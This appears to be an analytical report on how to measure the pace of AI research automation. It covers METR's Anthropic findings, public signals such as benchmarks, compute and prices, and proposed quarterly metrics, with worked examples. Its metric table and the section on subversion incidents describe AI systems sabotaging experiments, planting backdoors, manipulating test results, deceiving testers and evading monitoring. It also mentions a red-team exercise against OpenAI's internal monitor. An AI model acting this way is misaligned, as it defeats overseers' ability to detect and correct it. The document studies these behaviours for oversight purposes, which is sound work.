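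Tadepalli objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. An AI that surpassed every human AI researcher might still need slow-to-collect data from other fields. He argues that the doubled pace of improvement in Anthropic's models gives people who already expected this obstacle to hold AI back no reason to change their minds.

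## What outsiders can measure from public data

METR could investigate Anthropic only because Anthropic gave it access. Other outsiders must rely on public data, mainly released models and traces of the chips that run them. From these they can estimate how fast released models are improving, but they can tell much less about why, and almost nothing about unreleased models.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, warns that inferring the automation of AI research from indirect signals would be "far less reliable" than monitoring it inside the companies. The rate of capability progress is easier to observe, because anyone with access to two models can test both.

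| Public observation | What it can show | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs by outsiders | how fast released models improve | days or weeks after a release |
| Release dates | how often a company ships a model | the same day |
| Chips, data-centre power and training compute | whether more computing could explain faster progress | sometimes before the chips start work |
| Price of a fixed level of capability | how fast existing abilities get cheaper | when a cheaper model goes on sale |
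| Lag of open-weight models | how soon others can match a frontier model | months later, when an open model catches up |
| Public software releases | whether extra code becomes finished products | months after people write the code |

### Benchmark runs on private questions

The best public evidence comes from benchmarks that outsiders write and run, with the questions kept secret. If the questions leak, a model may learn the answers in training and score higher without being more capable. If newer models have seen more leaked questions than older ones, their higher scores look like acceleration. Sarma and colleagues add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They recommend keeping question sets secret and introducing new questions each month, although new questions can change the test's difficulty.

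Benchmark problems are often only partly secret. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. Epoch AI put 20 of them in a private holdout set so it can check whether a model does worse on those than on the rest. But with only 20 problems, the standard error is 11 percentage points for a model that solves half of them. Testing a closed model also requires sending the questions to the developer's servers.

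Test scores also depend on the tools a model uses. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent improvement probably came from tools such as code interpreters, not from larger models. Outsiders can check this by running old and new models with the same tools. Marcus also points out that METR's tasks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview only when the required success rate was 50%. Requiring 80% or 95% would leave plenty of room to measure further progress.

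Even a well-run test gives only an approximate score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, an ECI score of 154, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. At 15 points a year, that interval spans about five and a half months of progress, so a single model's score can't show when an acceleration began. Epoch AI also moved the ECI to a new statistical method in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*, so analysts should compare only scores from the same edition of the index.

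### Release dates, chips and power

Release dates are exact, but companies choose them. A company whose models improve by 15 points a year on a benchmark can release one every six months, each 7.5 points better than the last, or one every two months, each 2.5 points better. The second schedule produces three times as many models at the same rate of improvement, so shorter gaps between releases are weak evidence of faster progress without the scores.

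Data on computing power help to test whether a company's models are improving faster simply because it has more chips. Outsiders estimate the computing used to train a model in one of two ways:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

training compute = chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Companies rarely publish both, so outsiders often have to use the second formula. If 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 90 days at 40% of full speed, they perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the run actually lasted 60 days at 30% of full speed, the true total is half that estimate.

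A data centre's electricity supply limits how many chips it can run. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 140 megawatts can support at most 100,000 chips. Researchers can often estimate the supply from planning documents and satellite images before the site opens, so it is the earliest public signal.

Chip shipments provide another check. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The chip count understates the growth in computing power because the newer chips were more powerful. The computing power shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s (an older Nvidia chip used as a common unit).

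None of this shows how a company divides its chips between training, experiments and customers. Outsiders could tell that Anthropic was using more compute, but METR needed internal records to rule out faster growth in training compute. No public record shows whether experiment compute grew unusually fast.

### Prices, open-weight models and software

An analyst can track the price of a fixed level of capability by picking a benchmark score and recording, each quarter, the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. The price should be per completed task, since a newer model may cost less per word but use many more words.

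A falling price can exaggerate technical progress. Suppose the price of a task drops from $10 to $2 in a year, a factor of 5. If the seller's profit margin also fell from 60% to 20% of the price, its cost dropped from $4 to $1.60, a factor of only 2.5. If chips also came to provide 1.3 times as much computing per dollar, better methods account for a factor of about 1.9. Outsiders can see the price but usually have to guess the margin. Prices also measure how fast existing abilities are getting cheaper, and that rate can increase even when the best models are improving at the same rate as before.

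Developers publish the parameters of open-weight models, so anyone can download and run them. These models are useful for comparisons over long periods because outsiders can check their size and rerun them years later on new tests with modern tools, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model.

The lag between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it is slow to reveal acceleration. Suppose open-weight models trail closed ones by six months and both gain 15 points a year, until the closed models start gaining 30. The lag stays at six months for the next six months, because the open-weight models are still reaching scores that the closed ones passed before they sped up. It grows to nine months only by the end of the year. Open-weight developers can also train on answers from closed models, so a short lag doesn't prove they could have made the same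 progress on their own.

Public software releases are the least direct of the six. Demirer and colleagues found that releases grew far less than lines of code, but they studied programming in general. An AI company's own product releases would be more direct evidence, but they depend more on its product teams than on the researchers who build the next model.

### Could outsiders have seen Anthropic speed up?

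Outsiders can measure acceleration from public data to some extent. After METR's report came out, a pseudonymous blogger argued this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, by comparing each company's best public models with its own earlier ones on the ordinary ECI. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's acceleration is visible without the company's own index or any internal models, although the data are sparse and noisy.

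Yet Epoch AI found that the best score from any company kept rising at about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. Both findings can be true, because a company that is behind can speed up without raising the best score. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year throughout. A rival's rate rises from 13.6 points a year to 25.8, as Anthropic's would have at METR's ratio of 1.9x. The frontier's rate over the next year depends on how far behind the rival started:

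| Rival's starting gap | Rival's rate ratio | Rise in the best score | Frontier's rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.9x | 25.8 points | 1.8x |
| 6 points | 1.9x | 19.8 points | 1.4x |
| 12 points | 1.9x | 14 points | 1x |

With a gap of 12 points, the rival nearly catches the leader during the year, and the frontier shows no acceleration. The middle row happens to match the 1.4x that METR found when it included every developer's models, though METR fitted lines to the scores instead of comparing two endpoints.

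Once the faster company leads, the frontier has to rise at that company's rate. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has now "become the frontier". If its public models stay ahead and keep gaining 25.8 points a year, outsiders should see Epoch AI's trend steepen. If the trend doesn't steepen, either Anthropic has slowed down or its gains are in models it has not released.

The blogger suspects that coding agents contributed little to the bend. OpenAI's rate doubled in 2024, when agents were not good enough to help much, so Anthropic's may have doubled when it adopted the same large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. This would also explain why the acceleration has lasted, as OpenAI's did. But Anthropic released a model that could reason at length in February 2025, about eight months before the bend, so the explanation works only if Anthropic greatly expanded this kind of training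 later.

Part of the bend could also come from Anthropic improving Claude's mathematics. Alexander Barry of Epoch AI (2026) found that Claude models usually do better on software engineering, and worse on mathematics, than expected from their general ECI scores. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics score was within one point of the general score, a smaller gap than in earlier models. If mathematics made up a quarter of the index, closing a four-point gap would raise the general score by about one point, which is too little to explain a doubling that lasts a year.

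Outsiders would still have needed time to notice the acceleration. At 25.8 points a year, the scores of Anthropic's models move away from the old trend by about one point a month. If scores are uncertain by about 3.4 points either way, as Gemini 3 Pro's is, the gap takes three or four months to exceed that margin, and the public can see it only after the models are released.

### Tadepalli's check

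Tadepalli also tested METR's result against public data. In 80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, Rodriguez describes this as a partial check on whether Anthropic had only been catching up with its rivals, or had models less tuned to benchmarks than theirs. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the doubling but came away convinced. Rodriguez's account is evidence that a sceptic changed his mind, but it gives no figures for the check that could be compared with METR's 1.9x estimate.

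Tadepalli's later objection concerns the cause of the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them proportionally more computing for experiments, because researchers who test twice as many ideas need about twice as many chips. He concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%, rather than METR's 80%, and that this favours regulations that restrict computing for research.

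He uses Redwood Research's formula, in which research output doubles if labour and compute both double. Doubling labour alone would multiply output by 1.46, giving 46% of that gain. Arguably, AI caused the rest indirectly, because Anthropic would not have wanted so many extra chips without it. This indirect effect should count in a comparison with a world without AI, but not in a forecast of what better AI would do for a company that can't get more chips.

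The larger problem is that Tadepalli infers the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives. A company short of chips may be unable to act on its incentives, and outsiders have no record of what Anthropic did.

### Models the public never sees

Internal models are the largest gap in what outsiders can measure. Besides the three from 2026, METR identified an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022, according to The Indian Express, so the practice dates back to at least that year. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's McCandlish acknowledges it is "difficult for external observers" to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies.

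A change in how long a company waits before releasing its models can distort public data even if it eventually releases all of them. In this invented example, a company finishes training a model every four months, and each scores five points more than the last. Its true rate is always 15 points a year, but it takes longer and longer to release them:

| Model | Training ends | Score | Delay | Release | Public rate since the last release |
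|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | month 0 | 100 | 2 months | month 2 | |
| B | month 4 | 105 | 2 months | month 6 | 15 points a year |
| C | month 8 | 110 | 4 months | month 12 | 10 points a year |
| D | month 12 | 115 | 6 months | month 18 | 10 points a year |
| E | month 16 | 120 | 8 months | month 24 | 10 points a year |

Outsiders would conclude that progress had slowed by a third. If the delay grows by d months for every month between the ends of training runs, then:

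public rate = true rate / (1 + d)

Here d is 0.5 from model C onwards. If the company's true rate had doubled to 30 points a year while its delays grew in this way, outsiders would have seen a rise from 15 to only 20. A shrinking delay makes public data show an acceleration that did not happen. A constant delay, even a long one, makes public data late but leaves the slope correct.

Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals instead of relying on one. That helps when the signals have different flaws, but a longer delay between finishing a model and releasing it affects benchmark scores, release dates, prices and the lag of open-weight models. It does not affect the evidence on chips and power. This could matter soon, because Anthropic's chief executive has called for a voluntary slowdown and several rivals have supported him. If the companies responded by holding back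 finished models, public scores would level off whether or not training had slowed.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that the acceleration is visible only when internal models are included. This seems to contradict nostalgebraist, but the two are probably describing different trends, since Anthropic's bend is visible in public scores while the industry-wide frontier looks steady. Wildeford also estimates that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing as the public can. Even a released model may therefore do more for its developer than outside tests suggest.

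### Forecasts made in advance

Analysts who choose a baseline after seeing the results can pick one that makes progress look faster or slower. A forecast published in advance fixes the baseline. If models then do better than the forecast, progress was faster than the forecaster expected, though this comparison doesn't show why.

METR's time horizons provide a test from 2026. In January, METR published its estimate that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of 12 hours, which Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes as twice the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months before. Starting from GPT-5.2's six hours, METR's trend implied about 9.6 hours:

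6 × 2^(61/89) = 9.6

The result was 25% higher than that, but METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours easily includes 9.6, so it can't show that progress had sped up further. (METR's slower trend since 2019 implied 7.4 hours, and the interval includes that too.)

Results on the ECI were similar and less noisy. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154. At Epoch AI's rate of 15 points a year, the best score would have been about 160 when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, close to the 161 that outsiders estimated. Neither METR nor Epoch AI presented its trend as a formal forecast, but both had calculated it from earlier data. Public tests in spring 2026 therefore gave little evidence that the frontier was improving faster than the already fast trend since 2024.

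A single result can be luck, so a series of forecasts is more informative. If a forecaster's medians are accurate, about half of the results should be above them. If the errors are also independent, five results in a row would be above the median only about 3% of the time. But the errors are often related. If a test is too easy on coding, every model that is good at coding will beat the forecast.

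Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Testing the best-known predictions about acceleration itself also required private data. Ryan Greenblatt predicted an acceleration of at most 1.3x in 2026. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters published in 2025, the pace METR found does not arrive until early 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. Both predictions concern research inside a company, so public scores could not have settled them.

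Forecasters can help identify why scores rise by stating how much training compute each prediction assumes. Suppose one predicts a score of 170 if training compute triples and 174 if it grows tenfold. If the score reaches 174 and outside estimates show that compute only tripled, larger training runs are not enough to explain the result. Better methods, more experiments and help from AI would all be possible explanations.

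## What a consistent published metric would have to specify

AI companies already hold much of the data that outsiders lack, such as the scores of unreleased models and records of how they divide their chips. They publish some of it, but in forms that nobody can compare. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing how to audit AI companies before the companies make "structured, standardized claims" that an auditor could check. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but companies' claims about the pace of progress aren't standardized either.

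### Lists of indicators

Toner and colleagues sort the indicators worth tracking into three groups: measures of general AI capability, benchmarks of research skill, and signs of automation inside AI companies. They say the public depends on "patchy, voluntary releases" for information about research automation. They also warn that better data may not resolve the disagreement, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works. The data would resolve more of it if both sides said beforehand which results would change their minds.

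OpenAI thinks AI companies should have to publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, by which it means AI speeding up the development of later AI. Its November update separates the inputs to research, the process of research, and the resulting improvements in models. This division is useful because an input can grow a lot without improving the models much. In October, for example, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent computing a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, but this doesn't mean that the models improved 62% faster.

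The most detailed proposal comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe fourteen metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Who could collect it | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research benchmarks | AI's skill at coding, experiments and choosing ideas | companies, outside testers | tidier than real research; questions leak; scores reach the ceiling |
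| Team trials | results of AI alone, people alone, and both together | companies, outside researchers | expensive; results depend on the people chosen |
| Oversight tests | share of deliberate sabotage by an AI that monitoring catches | companies | AI acts on instructions, in an artificial setting |
| Misalignment tests | tendency to deceive, cheat or sabotage | companies, outside testers | models may notice that they are being tested |
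| Compute efficiency | yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed performance | companies; outsiders in part | misses gains at the top; doesn't identify the cause |
| Staff surveys | self-reported use of AI and gains from it | companies, using outside surveys | subjective; people forget work that AI has taken over |
| AI in major decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a training run | companies; governments in confidence | subjective; staff may understate AI's role |
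| Time allocation | how researchers divide their working time | companies, using outside software | misses mental effort; raises privacy concerns |
| Defect reviews | share of AI-made work with faults, by level of human review | companies | definitions of a fault differ; some faults go unnoticed |
| Subversion incidents | AI's attempts to undermine real research | companies; governments in confidence | hard to define; many attempts may go undetected |
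| Headcount and performance | number of researchers, and the spread of their output | companies; outsiders in part | hiring has many causes; individual output is hard to measure |
| Distribution of compute | computing used for training, experiments, agents and customers | companies, governments; outside estimates | companies sort their computing differently |
| Capital share | computing as a share of research spending | companies; governments in confidence | also changes with chip prices and training budgets |
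| Permission lists | what AI may do without human approval | companies | practice may differ from the rules |

The capital share is one of the easiest to calculate, because companies already keep accounts of both parts:

capital share = computing costs of research and development / total research and development spending × 100

The capital share should rise as AI takes over work from people, but it can also change even when the amount of automation stays the same. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff has a capital share of 75%. A 40% fall in chip prices would lower that share to 64%, while spending an extra $2 billion on a larger training run would instead raise it to 83%. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share together with the distribution of compute, which would show whether the money went to training or to agents.

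To measure time allocation, they propose software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. It would separate time spent writing code, designing experiments and attending meetings from time spent instructing AI systems and checking their work. To use these records in an estimate of uplift like Kwa's, a company would need figures from before its researchers had AI, so waiting to collect them makes such an estimate harder.

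Subversion incidents include sabotaged experiments, backdoors (hidden ways into a program) and manipulated test results. A company would record how serious each attempt was, how it was caught and whether the AI seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. A rising count could mean that AI makes more attempts or that monitoring has improved, so the company should also publish the detection rate from the oversight tests. Outsiders can help with those tests. In October 2026 METR described how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. That exercise was meant to find weaknesses, and measuring a detection rate would require testers to repeat a fixed set of attacks each time.

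Together, the fourteen metrics measure how much research AI does, and how well people oversee it, more than how fast models improve. Only compute efficiency tracks that speed directly. Chan and colleagues point out that the others can also miss the most important change if one human task delays otherwise automated research. By Amdahl's law, a small rise in the automated share of a job, from 95% to 99%, raises the maximum speed-up from 20x to 100x.

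Even a measure of compute efficiency would have to specify the size of the training run. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run about 30 times larger. A company could therefore report about four times as much progress from the same invention by choosing the larger run.

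### A named quantity and baseline

A published series should state precisely what it measures and hold the mix of tasks fixed, because an average success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents. In OpenAI's new figures, agents succeeded without human help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. If monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks and the other two kinds 40% each, the average is 40%. If researchers then delegate more monitoring, so that the shares become 60%, 20% and 20%, the average rises to 59% with the same agents.

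The baseline can change the answer just as much. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy in early 2026 set its threshold at two years of "2018 – 2024 AI progress" in one year. The version in force since July, as Cotra describes it, uses as its baseline the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. If a company gained an average of 6 points a year from 2018 to 2024, 10 points a year in its fastest sustained stretch, and 16 points a year now, its rate ratio would be 2.7x under the old rule and 1.6x under the new one.

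Whichever rule is better, readers can't compare figures from before and after such a change. A company should choose one baseline for its headline ratio and publish the scores and dates of all its past models, so anyone can calculate the ratio for another period.

### Every model, dated by the end of training

Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 put its acceleration at 1.7x, while METR arrived at 1.9x by including newer internal models. A company that decides case by case which internal models to include could therefore produce the trend it prefers, either by leaving out disappointing models or by counting an experimental one that did unusually well on the tests.

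A rule fixed in advance would prevent this. It could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the company's largest run so far, and any smaller model that 100 or more employees use for research. Failed runs above the compute threshold would count too. A company worried about revealing its plans could number the models instead of naming them.

The end of training also needs a definition, because companies often continue reinforcement learning after a model is in use. The simplest choice is the date the company last changed the version it tested. Publishing the release date too would let readers see whether the gap between internal and public models was growing.

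### Fixed reporting dates

A company that reports only when it has good news can make steady progress look faster than it is. If a company launches a model every eight months, each ten points better than the last, it gains 15 points a year. But from the day before one launch to the day of the next, its best score rises by 20 points in eight months, or 30 points a year, which is double the actual rate.

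Companies currently choose their own reporting dates. Anthropic has promised its own analysis only "in the coming weeks", ETV Bharat reported. Reports published 45 days after each quarter ends, covering models trained by its last day, would remove that choice. Results for a single quarter would still be noisy because a model might finish training a week before or after the deadline, so the headline rate should come from a line fitted to at least a year of models.

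Quarterly reports would also cover periods in which little happened. Testing whether acceleration is cumulative requires data from those periods, which a series made up of launches and breakthroughs omits.

### Frozen methods and recorded revisions

Measurement methods change often in this field. In November 2026 alone, Kinniment and colleagues at METR introduced much longer tasks, Epoch AI moved its capabilities index to a new statistical method, and OpenAI revised how it measures agents' success. Each change may be an improvement, but it can also alter the slope of any trend measured across it.

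A company should be free to change its method, because old tests become too easy. It should publish the method before it sees the results, including the tests, the tools each model may use, the number of attempts, the treatment of cheating and the formula for the trend. When it changes the method, it should calculate the figures for at least two quarterly reports with both the old and new versions, and keep the old figures available. Readers could then see how much of a change in the trend came from the models and how much from the method.

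Switching to a harder test is the most difficult change, because the two sets of scores have to be linked. Here is a simple case in which three models appear one year apart:

| Model | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 |
| B | 110 | 40 |
| C | too easy to measure | 70 |

Between A and B, 10 points on the old suite correspond to 20 on the new one, so each new point is worth half an old point. C scores 30 new points more than B, which converts to 15 old points:

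C = 110 + (70 − 40) × (110 − 100)/(40 − 20) = 125

Progress seems to have sped up from 10 points a year to 15, a rate ratio of 1.5x. Now suppose B's true score on the new suite is 44 and the test simply caught it on a bad day. Each new point is then worth only 10/24, or 0.42, of an old point:

C = 110 + (70 − 44) × (110 − 100)/(44 − 20) = 120.8

C's gain over B shrinks from 15 points to 11, and the rate ratio falls from 1.5x to 1.08x. A four-point error in one score for a year-old model caused nearly all of the apparent acceleration.

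The error matters so much because a lower score for B makes the step from A to B look smaller and the step from B to C look larger. With only two shared models, the rate ratio (30/20 or 26/24) comes entirely from the new suite, and the old suite only supplies the units.

More shared models make the link more reliable, particularly if some of them are nearly as strong as the newest one. The next table assumes that each shared model's old score differs from the straight line linking the suites by about 2 points (one standard deviation). It gives the resulting standard error in C's converted score:

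| Shared models | Their scores on the new suite | Standard error for C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 and 40 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | spread evenly from 20 to 40 | 4.0 points |
| 20 | spread evenly from 20 to 40 | 3.0 points |
| 10 | spread evenly from 20 to 65 | 1.4 points |

Ten models that reach up to 65 give a better link than twenty that stop at 40, because C is then only slightly outside the range of the data. So a company needs to introduce the new suite while the old one can still measure its best models, and run many models on both. If it waits until the old suite is too easy, it has to assume that the line stays straight beyond the last shared model, which the data can't test.

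### Price indices and their revisions

Statistical offices face the same problem when they measure inflation. The goods people buy change, so an office regularly replaces its old basket with a new one. It prices both baskets for an overlapping period and joins the two series there, as a company would join two test suites. But a link between AI tests may depend on a few models, so one wrong score could matter much more than one wrong price in an index that uses many thousands.

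The offices also publish on dates announced in advance, and they handle revisions in more than one way. The United States releases three estimates of its economic output for each quarter, about a month apart, and revises them again in later years as better data arrive. But it does not normally revise the main consumer price index, because pensions and contracts are tied to the published figure.

An AI metric could use both first-published and revised figures. If a safety policy requires stronger safeguards above a rate ratio of 2x, the first published figure should determine whether they apply, so that a company can't escape the requirement by revising its method later. Researchers studying the trend should use the revised series. Keeping every past version would also show whether a company's revisions tend to go in one direction.

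Good linking keeps a capability scale consistent over time, but it can't make equal steps on that scale equally important in the way that equal sums of money are.

### Inputs beside outputs

Readers cannot test explanations for a published rate without the inputs behind it, as the reaction to METR's findings shows. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that some sceptics attributed Anthropic's progress to spending on computing that was growing even faster than capability. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the public report did not include the figures readers would need to check this or do the same for experiment compute.

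Four inputs would cover most of what is disputed: the computing used for training, for experiments, and for research agents, and the number of research staff. A company could publish each as an index, with its 2025 average set to 100, instead of the true amounts. This would reveal less to rivals while still letting readers see whether an input had grown faster than before. Computing should be measured in operations, because spending at list prices would change whenever a company changed its prices.

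An index would not make the companies comparable, because one might count a trial run as training and another as an experiment. Chan and colleagues expect this inconsistency and suggest a program that labels each computing job by purpose. If several companies used the same program, the remaining differences would mostly reflect how they do research.

### Uncertainty ranges

If Anthropic's public risk report in August had given either a range or the probability of being above the 2x threshold, readers would have seen how close the company was to it. METR's later estimate of 1.9x, with an interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, implies roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2x, if the upper half of the interval follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Readers told only that the best estimate is below the threshold would probably guess a much lower chance.

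The statistical interval should appear separately from the analysts' wider overall range, as it did in METR's findings.

Outsiders should be able to check the ranges too. If a company forecasts its next result in each report and gives a 95% range, about 19 out of 20 results should fall inside. Collecting 20 results from quarterly reports takes five years, but a company whose first four results all fall outside its ranges has clearly been overconfident. The forecasts would also offset a weakness Chan and colleagues see in many of their metrics, which detect automation only after it has happened.

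### Attribution separate from the rate

According to Cotra, Anthropic's threshold has two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the baseline rate, and it must be plausible that research automation is the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or another input. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition. Readers can't tell from this statement which condition was still unmet, or whether Anthropic meant its current pace or the one it expected.

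A combined figure can also be the same for companies in very different situations. If one company's rate ratio is 2.5x and AI accounts for 40% of the acceleration, AI has added 0.6 to the ratio. AI has added the same amount at a second company if its ratio is 1.75x and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. Most of the first company's acceleration came from something else, which needs explaining. The second company depends much more on its AI tools, so better tools would probably speed it up more. The rate ratio comes from test scores and AI's share comes from surveys, experiments and judgement, so a company should report the two separately and name the method behind each.

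Survey questions about the cause could ask for a trade instead of a multiple. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing. If the alternative is having no agents at all, giving up 40% of the staff implies that agents multiply the output of the remaining people by 1/0.6, or 1.67. With Redwood Research's exponents, giving up 30% of the computing implies only 1.34x. The answers are still guesses, but the two results can be checked against each other, and both are far below the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's Slack polls.

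A repeated experiment would be better, because it would give a measured series where the companies now have only opinions. In November 2026 METR described a pilot in which it randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (gives it further training). If someone repeated this with each new model, the results could be multiplied together, as in a chained price index. An uplift of 1.3x from the first model to the second and 1.2x from the second to the third would make 1.56x in total. However, one narrow task can't represent all research, and every round would need new participants, because people who had already solved the problem would be faster the second time.

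### A specimen report

This is how a quarterly report might look. The company doesn't exist and every entry is invented.

**Example AI, third quarter of 2027 (all entries invented)**

| Entry | Previous quarter | This quarter | Range or note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score, all models, by end of training | 167 | 172 | 169 to 175 |
| Rate over the past 12 months | 18 points a year | 20 points a year | 15 to 26 |
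| Rate ratio (baseline: 12 points a year, January 2024 to September 2025) | 1.5x | 1.7x | 1.2x to 2.3x |
| Rate for released models only | 15 points a year | 14 points a year | 10 to 19 |
| Success on a fixed sample of 2-to-4-hour research tasks, without help | 40% | 41% | 36% to 46% |
| Training compute (2025 average = 100) | 260 | 310 | excludes trial runs |
| Experiment compute (2025 average = 100) | 210 | 240 | includes trial runs |
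| Agent compute (2025 average = 100) | 520 | 900 | research use only |
| Research staff (2025 average = 100) | 126 | 130 | excludes product teams |
| Researchers' time spent coding / checking AI work / on the rest | 24% / 21% / 55% | 20% / 25% / 55% | median researcher |
| AI's share of the acceleration | 45% | 50% | 20% to 75%; one trial, plus judgement |
| Subversion incidents per million agent-hours | 9 | 14 | test detection rate rose from 35% to 60% |
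| Revisions | | | previous rate ratio first published as 1.6x; two faulty tests removed |
| Withheld | | | names of three internal models |
| Forecast for next quarter's best score | | 177 | 172 to 183 |

The rate ratio has risen, but the range is too wide to conclude much from one quarter. Internal models are improving faster than released ones, so the public is seeing less of the progress. Agents use far more computing, but success on real research tasks has barely changed, and researchers spend more of their time checking AI's work. Reported subversion incidents have risen by more than half, but attempts seem to have fallen slightly after adjusting for the better detection rate, from about 26 to 23 per million hours.

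A single score would hide most of this. For example, an index that multiplied the rate ratio by the success rate on real tasks would stay the same if the ratio rose from 1.5x to 2x while the success rate fell from 50% to 37.5%. Naam thinks this kind of disagreement between benchmarks and real work matters most. Another METR study, from March 2026, gives a reason to expect such disagreements. It found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

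Separate series are also harder to manipulate. A company can train its models on problems like those in an index, but this will barely improve their success on real tasks, and it won't change the computing records. Publishing all fourteen of GovAI's metrics every quarter would be excessive, since staff tire of surveys and some of the metrics take a lot of work. The easier metrics could be published quarterly and the trials once a year.

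A safety policy can use a single row, such as the first published rate ratio, as the trigger for stronger safeguards, even if the metric has a dozen entries. The other rows would then help people judge whether that ratio measures what it appears to measure. The main argument for publishing only one number is that safety policies need a clear threshold and that people could otherwise quote whichever entry suits them, but choosing the row in advance would address both concerns.

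## The case for scheduled publication, and who would check the figures

No company yet publishes anything like Example AI's report on fixed dates. The argument that companies should do so has four premises:

1. Decisions about safeguards, pauses and regulation depend on how fast AI is improving.
2. Companies now choose when to disclose that rate and how to define it.
3. Fixed dates and definitions would remove much of that choice.
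4. The benefit would outweigh the cost.

The first three hold up fairly well. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth, because the evidence most useful to the public would also be useful to rival companies.

### What depends on the rate

Anthropic's safety policy depends directly on the rate, since a doubling triggers it. In *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, Kumari reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes AI development should move as quickly as confidence in its safety allows. Anyone applying that principle has to know how quickly development is moving.

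Pachocki proposed a different kind of rule in November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and OpenAI reports its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token)

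Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A lower score is better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 40%. A later model scored about 0.76, or 47%, and began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further new abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

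A company can obey a limit on the level of capability without knowing its rate of progress, but the rate determines how long it has to prepare. Suppose a company's score is 0.76, and it needs six months to build monitoring that it wants in place by the time the score falls to 0.70. It has nine months if the score falls by 0.02 a quarter, but only four and a half if it falls by 0.04.

The first premise is therefore sound for decisions about timing, but weaker for safeguards that are worth having however fast AI develops, such as protecting models from theft.

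### Dates and definitions that companies choose

OpenAI's perplexity scores illustrate the second premise. The company has tracked this measure for years, and its chart goes back to GPT-3.5, but it published the series only in late November 2026, after what Pachocki calls a steep acceleration that year. He attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and partly to automation. If regulators had received the chart every quarter, they could have asked about the acceleration while it was happening.

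OpenAI has also published two reports on its research agents. The September report covered January to July. The main comparison in the November report runs from March to October, when the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%. OpenAI may have had a good reason to start in March, but readers can't tell how much the choice of months affected the result.

A company can mislead people this way without publishing a false number. Suppose its rate ratio is always 1.5x, but its quarterly estimates vary around that value with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If it publishes only the highest of four independent estimates, it will report about 1.8x on average, compared with about 1.2x if it publishes only the lowest. It might prefer the higher figure when it wants to attract investors and the lower one when it wants to avoid a threshold.

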